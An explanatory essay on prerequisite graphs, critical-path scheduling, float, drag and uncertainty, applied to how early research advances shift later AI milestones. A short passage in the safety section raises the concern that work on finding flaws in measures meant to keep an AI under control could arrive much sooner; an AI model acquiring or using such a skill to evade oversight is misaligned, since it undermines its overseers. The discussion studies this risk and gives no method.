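# Prerequisite graphs and critical paths in the history and future of AI advances

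## What is a prerequisite graph, and why apply one to AI?

A prerequisite graph is a diagram of technical advances in which an arrow runs from each advance to the later ones that need it. Engineers have used similar diagrams since the late 1950s to schedule construction and weapons projects, and millions of players know a version from strategy games. A prerequisite graph helps answer whether everything that follows an idea would come two years early if a research group published the idea two years early.

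An earlier prerequisite often doesn't lead to an earlier invention. An hourglass needs blown glass, and glassblowing began in the Middle East about 2,000 years ago. Yet the oldest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, as the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois noted in the magazine Asterisk. If glassblowing had begun two years earlier, the hourglass probably wouldn't have appeared any sooner. Weather forecasting, by contrast, had to wait for the telegraph, because ships and horses were too slow to carry news ahead of the weather. An earlier telegraph could well have meant earlier forecasts.

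### Nodes, arrows and dates

Each point in such a diagram, called a node, stands for one advance, meaning a method, machine or result that other people can use. An arrow from A to B means that B needs A. The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, "directed" because every arrow has a direction and "acyclic" because following the arrows never leads back to the start. In a loop, A would have to exist before B and B before A, so neither could ever appear. Real technology seems to contain many loops. For example, engineers use computers to design the chips for better computers. The usual solution is to give each generation of chips its own node.

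A milestone is the later advance whose date someone wants to explain or predict, so it needs to be defined clearly enough to date. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958), one of the founding documents of this kind of planning, called for milestones that were "positive and tangible in nature". The Navy planners' existing charts relied on words like "evaluate" and "test", which left a lot of room for argument about when anyone had finished. Historical milestones can also be ambiguous. Oleg Losev had a working light-emitting diode in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays with it in 1968. Explaining what delayed the LED requires first choosing among these dates, which span 41 years. "The first useful chatbot" is just as hard to date.

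The last term is the counterfactual date, which is when an advance would have arrived had some earlier event gone differently. Suppose a group publishes in 2015 what others would have found in 2017. Without that group, the idea's counterfactual date is 2017, so the group brought the idea forward by two years. How far the group brought forward a later milestone is a separate calculation, because it also depends on when the milestone's other prerequisites arrive. Counterfactual dates can only be estimated, not observed, and most disagreements about which ideas mattered come from different estimates of these dates.

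### From construction sites to technology trees

The method grew out of two projects that ran at nearly the same time. In December 1956 Morgan Walker, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, joined a small group looking for better ways to run engineering work. Within weeks he had taken the scheduling problem to James Kelley, a mathematician at Remington Rand, which leased a computer to DuPont.

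In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) began by separating planning from scheduling. A planner lists the jobs in a project and the order they must come in before anyone sets dates. The order depends on the work itself, so builders must put up the forms before they can pour the concrete. For each job, the planner identifies which jobs come immediately before and after it and which can go on at the same time. Kelley and Walker handled projects of up to 1,600 jobs this way. Once each job has a duration, a computer can find the chain of dependent jobs that takes longest. A delay to any job on that chain delays the whole project. A job outside the chain may have time to spare, in which case Kelley and Walker called it a "floater".

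Planners now call the longest chain the critical path and the spare time float, or slack. Kelley and Walker first called it the "main chain". The term "critical path" came from the developers of a rival system, PERT, as Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recalled in *The origins of CPM*. The Navy had started PERT on 27 January 1958, with the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile maker Lockheed, to track a ballistic missile programme that might involve more than 5,000 events.

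PERT is the closer ancestor of a graph of research ideas, because much of the missile programme was research. The U.S. Navy planners acknowledged that they were trying to schedule intellectual work with little past experience to go on, and that its unpredictable results would keep forcing them to change the plan. So they asked engineers for a range of times instead of a single figure.

The original papers draw their diagrams differently, which can confuse people who look them up. In DuPont's diagrams, an arrow was a job, and the point where arrows met was the moment when some jobs ended and others could begin. In a prerequisite graph, each node is an advance, and the arrows show only dependence. Kelley and colleagues showed that the two styles are mathematically equivalent. A more serious difference is that Kelley and Walker assumed each job was finished before the next began. But researchers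 build on drafts, talks and rumours, so the date on a published paper can be later than when the idea became useful to others.

The invention of the critical path method is a decent example of a counterfactual date. If Kelley and Walker had never met, something very like it would probably have existed by 1959 or 1960. They later thought that "any number of different people might have invented it." PERT's developers worked independently and, according to Weaver's *A Brief History of Scheduling* (2014), were only 6 to 12 months behind. Two DuPont mathematicians, Philip Hayward and John Robinson, had also proposed a computer scheduling system in December 1956, but would have needed money from outside their department to continue.

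Technology trees come from games. The board game *Civilization* had one in 1980, and Sid Meier's computer game of the same name made the idea famous in 1991. A player has to research one technology to unlock the next. Historians and critics have complained about this ever since. *Technology Trees*, a comparison of four historical strategy games, identifies the fixed sequence that the trees impose on history as one form of determinism. It also finds that all four games include different technologies and give them different effects, so an arrow in a tree is not enough reason to believe that one technology required another.

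Fortier-Dubois has tried to build a historically accurate tree. When he described it in Asterisk, it began with stone tools, ended with robotaxis, and held over 1,550 technologies joined by some 1,700 connections. It had grown to 1,919 technologies and 2,239 connections by July 2025, when Downes (2025) recommended it in a post titled *Historical Tech Tree*. Fortier-Dubois assembled the first version by hand, mostly from Wikipedia, and noted each case where an article described one invention as improving, applying or resulting from another.

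The tree averages little more than one connection per technology, far too few to list everything each invention needed (a car needs an engine, fuel, wheels and more). It is much better for recording where ideas came from than for working out dates, and Fortier-Dubois does not offer it as a way to predict the next big technology.

### What an arrow can mean

In a construction schedule, an arrow from A to B has one agreed meaning, but in the history of technology people use it for at least three claims. The first is that B could not exist without A. The second is that A made B easier, so without A, B would have come later or at greater cost. The third is that the people who made B happened to build on A, when something else would have worked as well. Fortier-Dubois acknowledges this mixture, describing the connections in the *Historical Tech Tree* as "prerequisites, improvements, inspirations,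 and so on".

The mixture does no harm in a history, but it would mislead someone trying to calculate dates. One of his best stories runs from the revolver to the cinema. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen adapted the turning mechanism of a Colt revolver for a camera that could photograph Venus as it crossed the sun. Janssen inspired the scientist Étienne-Jules Marey, whose "photographic gun" probably inspired the movie camera that Thomas Edison and William Kennedy Dickson built in 1891. The story may be right about who learned from whom, but it doesn't show that inventing the movie camera required the revolver, or that films would have come earlier if the revolver had.

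The bicycle helped the aeroplane more. The Wright brothers sold and repaired bicycles, and they used a bicycle-style chain to drive their propellers. This surely saved them work, though someone could probably have flown without it. Such an aid can still make an invention arrive earlier, by as much time as it saves.

Even the people involved in an advance find it hard to tell a strict requirement from an aid. Walker concluded in the 1950s that only computers could handle the mass of data in DuPont's construction plans. A few years later, John Fondahl of Stanford University developed a version of the critical path method that builders could do by hand, and most scheduling software now follows his procedure. The computer may have been indispensable at DuPont's scale, but it was only an aid to the method in general.

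### A few terms from AI

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This is the foundation for its ability to answer questions, translate and write computer code. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units when the model makes mistakes, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that helps the model pick out the most important parts of its input, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

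Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but has not been specifically trained as an assistant.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a base model to some purpose. Developers might train the model on medical scans, or on examples of good answers to questions. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise ones they don't. When the rewards reflect people's judgements of the outputs, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. All this work on a base model is called post-training.

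Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is expensive. By the report's estimate, the chips, data and specialised labour for a leading system built from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute belongs in the graph even though it isn't an idea, because a method that works only on ten thousand chips can't be used until someone has that many, however early its inventor thought of it.

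Today's chatbots descend from the transformer, so a family tree of AI would have an arrow from one to the other. That arrow doesn't show whether chatbots could have existed without the transformer, or would only have cost more.

### Why safety researchers ask

Much of the interest in these questions comes from people who work on AI safety, many of whom want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay about the costs and benefits of safety techniques, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this aim, which is to slow the development of harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones. This is difficult if the same idea leads to both.

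There are reasons to think that safety research often speeds up AI progress. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time left before very powerful systems arrive. For example, tools for looking inside a model help its developers understand what they are building and so build faster. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two past examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an attempt to make models do what people want, and it also made them more capable in general. The prompt "let's think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but by this account it led to the reasoning models that followed.

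The arrow in both cases doesn't show how long the later advance would have taken without the earlier one, which is what people disagree about. A researcher who replied to the essay accepted that safety work has some side effects on capabilities, but thought them small because AI companies already work so hard to improve general abilities that somebody else would soon find any broadly useful training technique. The essay's writer thinks people use this argument too conveniently, since they can't easily maintain all at once that their research is tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities research, and that capabilities research has no easy gains left.

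The reply to that drew an analogy with Ainu, a language of northern Japan. One of its few living speakers could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at doing so in English. This seems right for knowledge as specialised as a rare language, but it is less reassuring about skills that are useful nearly everywhere, such as sound reasoning on messy questions.

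Others object to any argument that somebody else would have published the technique anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* lists it among the arguments that do not meet the high bar of evidence needed to justify speeding up AI. A prerequisite graph doesn't show how high that bar should be, but it does make part of the disagreement a question of how many months a publication sped up AI. If others would have published the same technique three months later, publishing early brought the technique forward by three months, and later systems by three months at most and perhaps not at all.

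The answer also depends on the milestone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that countries and companies can often share safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. But it also describes worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents (systems that act with some independence), and calls progress there "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A better way to make agents reliable could therefore lead businesses to rely on them sooner, without much changing when a laboratory first builds a more capable one.

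The researcher who played down side effects on general abilities was more worried about skills that companies are not trying to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to keep an AI under control. Because nobody else is working on such a skill, it may not otherwise appear for years, and a single group could make it arrive much sooner.

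## How far does one early advance move a later milestone?

An invented history of AI with five advances is enough to show how to calculate the effect of an early idea on a later milestone:

- T, a new architecture (the overall design of a neural network), arrives in year 5.
- H, enough compute to train a very large model at a price some company will pay, arrives in year 6.
- L, a large language model, needs both T and H, and then two years of work.
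- F, a method for training models on people's feedback, arrives in year 4.
- M, a useful assistant, needs both L and F, and then one year of work.

The advances resemble real ones, but the dates are only there to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The date rule

Work on an advance starts when its last prerequisite arrives, so the advance arrives on that date plus its own working time. T and H arrive in years 5 and 6, so work on L starts in year 6 and ends in year 8. F arrives in year 4 but goes unused for four years, because work on M also needs L. That work starts in year 8 and ends in year 9. Kelley and Walker gave the same rule, in terms of construction jobs, as the first formula of their 1959 paper.

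If each letter stands for the date of that advance, and "max" means the largest number in the brackets, then:

M = max(L, F) + 1 = max(T + 3, H + 3, F + 1) = max(8, 9, 5) = 9

The middle step replaces L with the later of T and H, plus two years. Each of the three terms now describes one chain of dependent steps that ends at M, and M's date is the length of the longest chain. The same substitution works in any prerequisite graph. Because the graph has no loops, repeated substitution eventually reaches advances with no prerequisites, leaving a list of chains. Kobayashi and Odagiri (2012), in *Tropical geometry of PERT*, state the general result that the earliest finishing time is the largest total time along any path.

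The critical path is the longest chain, measured in time rather than in number of steps. Here it runs from H through L to M. If F had arrived in year 12, the chain from F to M would have been the critical path, despite having fewer steps.

A big graph can contain far too many chains to list, but a computer can instead apply the date rule to one advance after another, looking at each arrow once. The calculation time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of arrows, as *Min cost flow on unit capacity networks and convex cost K-flow* (2016) notes.

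The rule gives the earliest possible date. It assumes that work begins as soon as the last prerequisite arrives, and that the work takes equally long whenever it begins. Both assumptions are doubtful for research. A team waiting for H can collect training text in the meantime, which leaves less than two years of work once H arrives. A more careful graph would give the collected text its own node. An early F might also help a little even though it isn't what delays M, because people with four years' practice in using feedback may build the assistant faster. The results below apply to strict requirements with fixed working times, known dates and no substitutes.

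### Float and drag

An advance's float is how long it can be delayed without delaying the milestone. Planners find it by working backwards from the milestone. For M to arrive in year 9, both L and F must arrive by year 8. F arrives in year 4, so it has four years of float. For L to arrive in year 8, T and H must arrive by year 6, which gives T one year of float and H none.

Advances in the same chain share their float. Suppose F took a year of work and grew out of an earlier experiment, P, in year 3. P and F would each have four years of float, but these would be the same four years, so if P came three years late, F would have only one left. In *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float*, from the U.S. Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, total float is how long a step can be delayed without delaying the final date, and free float is how long it can be delayed without delaying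 the next step. P would have four years of total float but no free float, because any delay to P immediately delays F, even if it doesn't delay M. "Float" on its own means total float here.

Float is always zero for advances on the critical path, so it doesn't help someone choose which of them to speed up. Stephen Devaux, a project management consultant, introduced a measure called drag in 1999 to fill this gap. An advance's drag is the most time by which its earlier arrival can bring the milestone forward before another chain becomes the longest. H has a drag of one year. If H arrives in year 5 instead of year 6, M arrives in year 8 instead of year 9. Bringing H forward any further doesn't help, because L would still have to wait for T.

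According to Devaux's *The Drag Efficient* (2012), a critical activity's drag is its whole duration if nothing runs in parallel with it. Otherwise, its drag is the smaller of its duration and the least float among the parallel activities. In Devaux's example of a 60-day project, one critical activity takes 20 days but has a drag of only 3 days, because a parallel activity has 3 days of float. Another takes 5 days and has a drag of 5, so someone trying to save time would do better to start with that one.

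The recipe also shows where time could be saved in the invented history. L takes two years of work, and only F, which has four years of float, runs in parallel with it. L's drag is therefore two years, twice that of H. H is L's binding prerequisite, meaning the one that arrived last and so set L's date, but faster work on L could save more time than earlier compute could.

### Why early and late are not symmetrical

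One formula covers every case in which a single advance moves. Let *a* be the date of the advance, and let *r* be the time that the longest chain from there to the milestone still takes. Let *c* be the length of the longest chain that avoids the advance altogether. If everything else stays fixed, then:

milestone's date = max(*a* + *r*, *c*)

For H, *a* is 6, *r* is 3 and *c* is 8. The chain through H is one year longer than its nearest rival, and this lead is H's drag. For T, *a* is 5, *r* is 3 and *c* is 9. The chain through T is one year shorter than the longest, and this gap is T's float. Moving an advance by D years changes *a* by D, which gives four results:

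- An advance on the critical path that comes D years earlier shortens the longest chain until another chain is just as long. The milestone comes earlier by D or by the drag, whichever is smaller.
- An advance off the path that comes earlier shortens a chain that was already too short to matter. The milestone doesn't move.
- An advance off the path that comes D years later uses up its float first. The milestone slips by D minus the float, or not at all if the float is at least D.
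- An advance on the path that comes D years later makes the longest chain D years longer. The milestone slips by all of D.

In the invented history, the results look like this:

| What changes | L arrives | M arrives | Effect on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 8 | Year 9 | |
| F two years early (year 2) | Year 8 | Year 9 | None |
| H three years early (year 3) | Year 7 | Year 8 | One year sooner |
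| F five years late (year 9) | Year 8 | Year 10 | One year later |
| T three years late (year 8) | Year 10 | Year 11 | Two years later |
| H three years late (year 9) | Year 11 | Year 12 | Three years later |

Achieving H three years earlier brings the milestone forward by only one year, but achieving it three years later delays the milestone by three. Drag limits how much time any single advance can save, but there is no limit to how much delay it can cause.

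American defence officials use the last of the four results to check contractors' schedules. The consultancy Ten Six (2017) describes a test in which the checker adds a large delay, often 600 days, to an early task on the critical path and notes how far the end date slips. It should slip by the full delay. If it slips by less, the supposed critical path has a break in it. The same test would work on a graph of AI history. If delaying an indispensable idea by a century doesn't delay the milestone, the graph is missing an arrow.

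This asymmetry matters for arguments about credit. If a historian shows that nobody could have built an assistant without T, that is good evidence that a late enough T would have delayed M, but no evidence that an earlier T would have brought M forward. In the example, T is strictly necessary, yet M would not have arrived any sooner if T had come earlier.

Credit for work already done depends on how much later the milestone would have come without that work. Suppose a group published T in year 5. If others would have found T in year 8, the group brought M forward by two years, but if they would have found it in year 6, the group did not bring M forward at all. A group deciding whether to hurry needs to start from the date when the advance would arrive anyway and calculate how much sooner the milestone would come if the advance arrived earlier.

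It can be sensible to pay for float. A working data centre needs both chips and electricity, and in 2026 Amazon was buying chips well before it had the power for all of them. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarises internal emails seen by Business Insider. Amazon expected to take in about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August and roughly $3 billion more each month. Some of its American sites couldn't yet power them, so the racks went into warehouses. Getting chips another month early would not provide any computing sooner at those sites, but getting them after the power was ready would leave an expensive building idle. Amazon was willing to tie up billions to secure scarce hardware early, and a spokesperson called storing the racks "best business practice".

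The problem isn't confined to Amazon. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that through 2028 American data centre developers will be about a third short of the electricity needed to run the chips the bank expects to be sold. But float is not always a complete waste, since companies could, as Bryant mentions, put new chips into existing data centres in place of older, less efficient ones. A graph with only strict requirements would miss this second route.

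Delays also spread further through a graph than gains do. Kelley and Walker found that only about 10% of the jobs were critical in their first full test, on a $10 million chemical plant. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and the company's ordinary schedulers had overlooked three of those. *Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) examines 77 real projects with combined budgets of over $10 billion and reports that the share of critical jobs shrinks as schedules grow. So a job picked at random in a large project is probably off the critical path, and finishing it early would not make the project end sooner.

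Vazquez and colleagues conclude that delay is a property of the whole network, not just of the critical path. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) describes how a delay longer than the spare time before the next activity makes that activity late too, which can start a cascade.

Applying the 10% figure to AI would be rash because planners list every delivery, whereas people who draw graphs of AI history usually include a few dozen advances that they already believe were important. In the invented history, three of the five advances are on the critical path. If the graph also included the hundreds of minor tools that the developers of L must have used, most of which were available years earlier, that share would drop to almost zero, but M's date would stay the same.

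### Why gains do not add up

If H alone comes two years early, M comes one year sooner. If T alone comes two years early, M doesn't move. If both come two years early, T arrives in year 3, H in year 4, L in year 6, and M in year 7. M then comes two years sooner, although the separate gains add up to only one year.

The opposite happens with delays. If T is three years late, M slips from year 9 to year 11. If H is two years late, M also slips to year 11. If both are late, M still arrives in year 11, because T and H both arrive in year 8. Whoever was responsible for either delay could then truthfully say that M would have been just as late without it.

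There is therefore no natural way to divide the years among the contributors. Saving a year on any one of H, the work for L or the work for M would bring M forward to year 8, so three groups could each claim the same year as theirs to save. Devaux gives the example of an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in February 1991, after a software fault had left a Patriot missile battery unable to track it. Corrected software arrived the next day. Army officials attributed the delay to the time it took to arrange transport, the last step. Devaux replies that saving a day on any step with at least a day of drag might have saved the soldiers.

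Repeated gains on the same chain eventually stop moving the milestone. If H and T keep moving earlier together, M moves earlier too, but only by four years. At that point L arrives in year 4, the same year as F, and M arrives in year 5. Further progress on H and T doesn't move M unless F comes earlier too, even though F began with more float than anything else in the graph. Kelley and Walker likewise observed that more jobs become critical as a schedule is compressed. At their chemical plant, so few jobs were critical at first that they could finish two months sooner at no extra cost, and another two months sooner for 1% more in direct costs.

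The effect of speeding up one step is easy to misjudge without calculating it. An engineer at a defence contractor told Devaux about a customer who wanted one part of a project six weeks sooner. The team flew in from across the continent and spent a day agreeing on changes they thought would achieve this. When they entered the changes into the schedule, the part would finish only one day sooner. They spent the rest of the week on trial and error, and found that cutting one task from 12 days to 8 had no effect. The engineer thought a half-hour call would have been enough if they had understood drag.

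The shape of the graph can sometimes show which chain will become critical next, even when the dates are vague. Kobayashi and Odagiri give an example with six activities and five possible paths. If the critical path runs through activities 1, 4 and 6, and somebody speeds up activity 1, only the path through 2, 3 and 6 can replace it. They also prove that every path is critical for some set of working times, as long as the graph contains no redundant arrows (a direct arrow from A to C is redundant if A already leads to C through B). So nobody can tell from the diagram alone that an advance will never matter. F looks irrelevant to M's date only because of when the other advances arrived.

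### Critical for what?

An advance's float and drag depend on which milestone is being considered. Suppose the invented history also includes a translation program that needs only T, can run on the computers of the day, and takes one year of work. It arrives in year 6. If T comes two years early, translation also comes two years early, but the assistant doesn't come any sooner. Two people could therefore disagree about whether T "was a bottleneck" and both be right, if one is thinking of translation and the other of assistants. H is critical for the assistant but irrelevant to translation. F is not a prerequisite of L, so no delay to F could have held up the large model.

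Devaux once helped a client with this kind of problem when a customer wanted a component five weeks sooner than the schedule allowed. The component had more than 200 days of float in a three-year project, so the project's critical path didn't show how to deliver it sooner. Devaux and the client made the component the end point and removed every activity it didn't depend on. They then calculated a new critical path and new drags for the remaining activities, and found ways to save enough time to meet the date.

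Whether an advance is critical is also a separate question from whether it is important. GAO's *Best Practice 6* warns that a task everyone considers important may have plenty of float, while a mundane task such as staff training may be delaying the whole programme. The critical path also changes as work finishes early or late, so GAO tells managers to watch "near-critical" tasks too, which in a programme lasting years can include tasks with two or three months of float. T has only one year of float in a nine-year history, and the date given for H could easily be wrong by more than that. If H arrived in year 4, T was the binding prerequisite.

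## What changes when dates are uncertain or there is more than one route?

Uncertainty about a date can make it unclear which advance was critical. Suppose a historian of the invented AI industry is sure that the architecture T arrived in year 5, but thinks it equally likely that the compute H arrived in year 4 or year 6. If H arrived in year 6, bringing T forward by two years would not have made the assistant M arrive any sooner. If H arrived in year 4, work on the large model was waiting for T, and the same change would have brought M forward by one year. The expected gain is therefore half a year. T has a 50% chance of being on the critical path, and the diagram alone can't settle whether it was.

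H arrived in one of two years, but the historian doesn't know which. Someone planning future research doesn't know the dates either, and can use the same arithmetic.

### The chance of being on the critical path

Suppose M needs both X and Y and arrives as soon as it has them. X arrives in year 4 or year 8 with equal chance, and so does Y, independently of X. That makes four equally likely histories:

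| X arrives | Y arrives | M arrives | M if X is one year early | M if X is one year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | Year 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Year 4 | Year 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Year 8 | Year 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Year 8 | Year 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Average | | 7 | 6.75 | 7.75 |

M's expected date, averaged over the possible histories, is year 7. Bringing X forward by a year moves M forward by three months on average, because it helps only in the history where X comes late and Y comes early. Delaying X by a year delays M by nine months on average, because M is delayed whenever X arrives last or at the same time as Y.

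Ties cause the whole difference between three months and nine. Real advances can arrive on any day, so exact ties almost never happen, and the effect of a small change then depends on the advance's criticality, the probability that it is on the critical path. *If an advance arrives slightly earlier or later, the milestone's expected date moves in the same direction by the size of that change multiplied by the advance's criticality.* In each possible history, the milestone moves by the full amount if the advance is on the critical path and otherwise stays put, so the criticality is the share of histories in which the milestone moves. *Sensitivity Analysis and Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan, Fu and Marcus, 2021) credits the proof to Bowman in 1994.

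If X and Y are each equally likely to arrive at any moment between year 4 and year 8, X comes last half the time. Bringing X forward by one month therefore brings M forward by about half a month on average.

The rule overstates the gain from a larger change, because X becomes less likely to be critical as it moves earlier. Wan and Fu (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Arc Criticalities in Stochastic Activity Networks*, base their calculations on a threshold. In one of their examples, a rival chain takes 31 units of time and the rest of activity 2's own chain takes 7, so activity 2 is critical only if it takes at least 24. Anyone who shortens it below that gains nothing more. The gain from a large change is therefore the sum of many small gains, each with a lower criticality than the one before:

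gain from arriving D years earlier = ∫₀ᴰ C(s) ds

Here C(s) is the probability that the advance is still critical after it has been brought forward by s years. In the example, bringing X forward by a year makes M's expected date 4.6 months earlier, not six, while delaying X by a year makes it 7.4 months later. However early X comes, M's expected date can't move forward by more than eight months, because M also requires Y.

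Shortening a step with high criticality doesn't always save much time. *On the sensitivity of project variability to activity mean duration* (1999) mentions Williams's criticism that the measure isn't always informative. A one-day formality that every chain passes through has a criticality of 100%, but shortening it saves at most a day.

The calculation also depends on whether the dates move together. In the version with only years 4 and 8, if X and Y always arrive in the same year, perhaps because both depend on the same funding, bringing X forward by a year gains nothing. If one always arrives in year 4 and the other in year 8, the same change gains six months on average, even though X's own odds are the same in both cases. AI advances share funders, hardware and often authors, so their dates probably move together to some extent, and treating them as independent could give a badly wrong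 result.

### Why average dates are too optimistic

X and Y each arrive in year 6 on average, but M's expected date is year 7. Putting the two averages into the date rule from the last section would give year 6. PERT, the Navy's planning method, has the same well-known fault, because its users usually replaced the engineers' ranges of times with averages before looking for the longest chain. Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in 1962 that the result is always optimistic (Möhring, 2012, *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*).

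In every possible history, the milestone can't arrive until the chain with the latest average finish is complete, so the milestone's average date can't be earlier than that chain's. The two averages are equal only if that chain is certain to be the longest. Otherwise, a different chain finishes later in some histories, which makes the milestone's average date later than the chain's.

More prerequisites make the error worse. In Möhring's example, several jobs run side by side, and each takes anywhere from zero to two units of time, with an average of one. With eight such jobs, the chance that all of them finish within one unit is 1 in 256, and the last finishes after 1.78 units on average. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which PERT made a manager's chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor. The error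 is a concern when several parallel chains have similar average durations and each is very uncertain.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* uses the example of a new building whose electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%. With a third test at the same odds, the chance that all three do is 22%. The same guide describes the February 2011 schedule for a Coast Guard ship, in which 57 chains of work converged on the milestone that worried officials most. The milestone was already five days behind, and nobody had done a risk analysis. Even if each chain independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance of all 57 doing so would be 56%.

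Something similar probably happens in AI forecasting. A forecaster who lists ten requirements for a future system, gives each a sensible median date and uses the latest date as the forecast will tend to predict the system too early. The last requirement to be met may well be one that the forecaster expected to be met with time to spare.

Calculating the expected date exactly is much harder than applying the date rule. *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures* (Krivulin, 1993) says that a formula is usually very difficult or impossible to get even for a network of six activities. Möhring reports a proof by Jane Hagstrom that makes a fast exact method for large networks very unlikely. The usual solution is simulation, in which a computer draws a date or duration for everything uncertain, works out when the milestone arrives, and repeats this thousands of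 times. The share of runs in which an advance is on the critical path estimates its criticality.

### When something else would have done

Now let S be a substitute for X that arrives in year 6 for certain. M needs Y and either X or S, so its date is:

M = max(min(X, S), Y)

The "min" is the earlier of the arrival dates of X and S. If X and Y can again each arrive in year 4 or year 8, M's expected date improves from year 7 to year 6.5. Bringing X forward by a year now gains nothing, because a late X would still arrive in year 7, after S. M's expected date improves only if X comes more than two years earlier, and even three years earlier gains only three months. If nobody ever invents X, M's expected date slips to year 7. X therefore brings M forward by six months on average, whereas without S, M would be impossible without X.

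A substitute limits how much delay a single advance can cause, which had no limit in the last section. Suppose a rival architecture, R, arrives in year 7 of the invented history and does the same job as T. If nobody ever finds T, work on the large model starts in year 7 and M arrives in year 10, only one year late.

That assumes R can run on the same compute. If R needs much more, and that amount becomes affordable only in year 9, then losing T delays M by three years, to year 12. A substitute has its own prerequisites, so the delay depends on when the whole alternative route would be complete.

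*Parameterized complexity of scheduling unit-time jobs with generalized precedence constraints* (Büsing, Draeger and Mathwieser, 2025) uses a notation for such cases in which each job has a logical formula listing what must come before it. An "and" job needs everything on its list, and an "or" job needs at least one thing on it. An "and/or" job needs at least one item from each of several groups, as M needs Y and one of X and S. An "or/and" job needs everything in at least one group, as the large model needs either T with its compute or R with its larger compute. The paper illustrates the "or/and" type with a village whose roads are blocked by fallen trees, where rescuers must clear every tree from at least one road before an evacuation.

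"Either/or" arrows also make some loops harmless. If B needs A, but A needs only B or C, then A can start from C, and B can follow. Engineers design chips on computers that contain chips, but this loop could start because people designed the first chips by hand.

Many of the earlier results reverse for substitutes. If X and S both arrive in year 6, and Y is already there, bringing either X or S forward brings M forward, but delaying only one of them does not delay M. Average dates also become pessimistic rather than optimistic. If three independent advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time from year 4 to year 8, each has an average date of year 6. M arrives in year 7 on average if it needs all three, but in year 5 if any one is enough. A forecaster who forgets about substitutes will therefore tend to put the milestone too late, which may partly cancel the opposite error or outweigh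 it.

Kääb's *Scheduling with AND/OR-Networks* examines what "critical" can mean once a graph has both kinds of arrow. It considers groups of jobs that change together, and finds that a job that can help speed up the project can't always help delay it. Deciding whether a particular job belongs to any such group is also NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large graph. The difficulty comes from searching through combinations of changes. A historian who wants to know what one advance was worth can change its date and recalculate the milestone's date, which is quick.

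### Other assumptions that can fail

Much of the last section rests on the rule that if an advance is off the critical path, bringing it forward changes its own date but not the milestone's. Under uncertainty, the rule still holds in each possible history, but nobody knows for sure which advances were off the path.

When one advance can substitute for another, speeding up an advance that is off the critical path can make the result arrive sooner. Suppose X arrives in year 8, Y in year 4 and S in year 10. M then arrives in year 8, and S has no effect on that date. If S arrives in year 5 instead, it opens a faster route, and M also arrives in year 5, three years sooner. This could not happen in a graph with only strict requirements.

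The date rule treats an advance as absent one day and available the next, but engineers often start on the next step while the last one is still changing. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* explains when this makes sense, using the development of pagers and car doors as examples. According to *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, the decision depends on how much the earlier work is still changing and how much rework each change causes. For example, a factory that makes a mould from an unfinished design may have to remake it if the design changes.

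The rule still applies when steps overlap, except that work on M can start once there is a rough version of its last prerequisite. An early version of a prerequisite that isn't delaying M still doesn't help. The usual fix is to define the node as a version good enough to start work from, rather than the finished version.

The rule breaks when progress on one prerequisite reduces how much is needed of another. In the original invented history, bringing T forward by two years had no effect on M. But suppose the extra time lets people refine T until the large model needs only half as much compute, and the affordable amount doubles every year. Enough compute then exists in year 5 instead of year 6, so M arrives a year sooner even though T had float. AI methods and compute can partly substitute for each other, so this exception is likely to matter.

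When tasks can partly overlap, shortening a critical task can also make the whole project longer. *Project Scheduling with Generalized Precedence Relations* (Bianco, Caramia and Giordani, 2021) discusses such schedules. Suppose a test can't end before a part arrives on day 10, staff can't interrupt the test once it begins, and training can start as soon as the test does. A six-day test can begin on day 4, but a four-day test has to wait until day 6, which delays the training by two days. In practice the staff would probably avoid the delay by starting early and working more slowly, so this effect gives little reason to fear faster research. It is still a good reason to check what each arrow in the graph requires.

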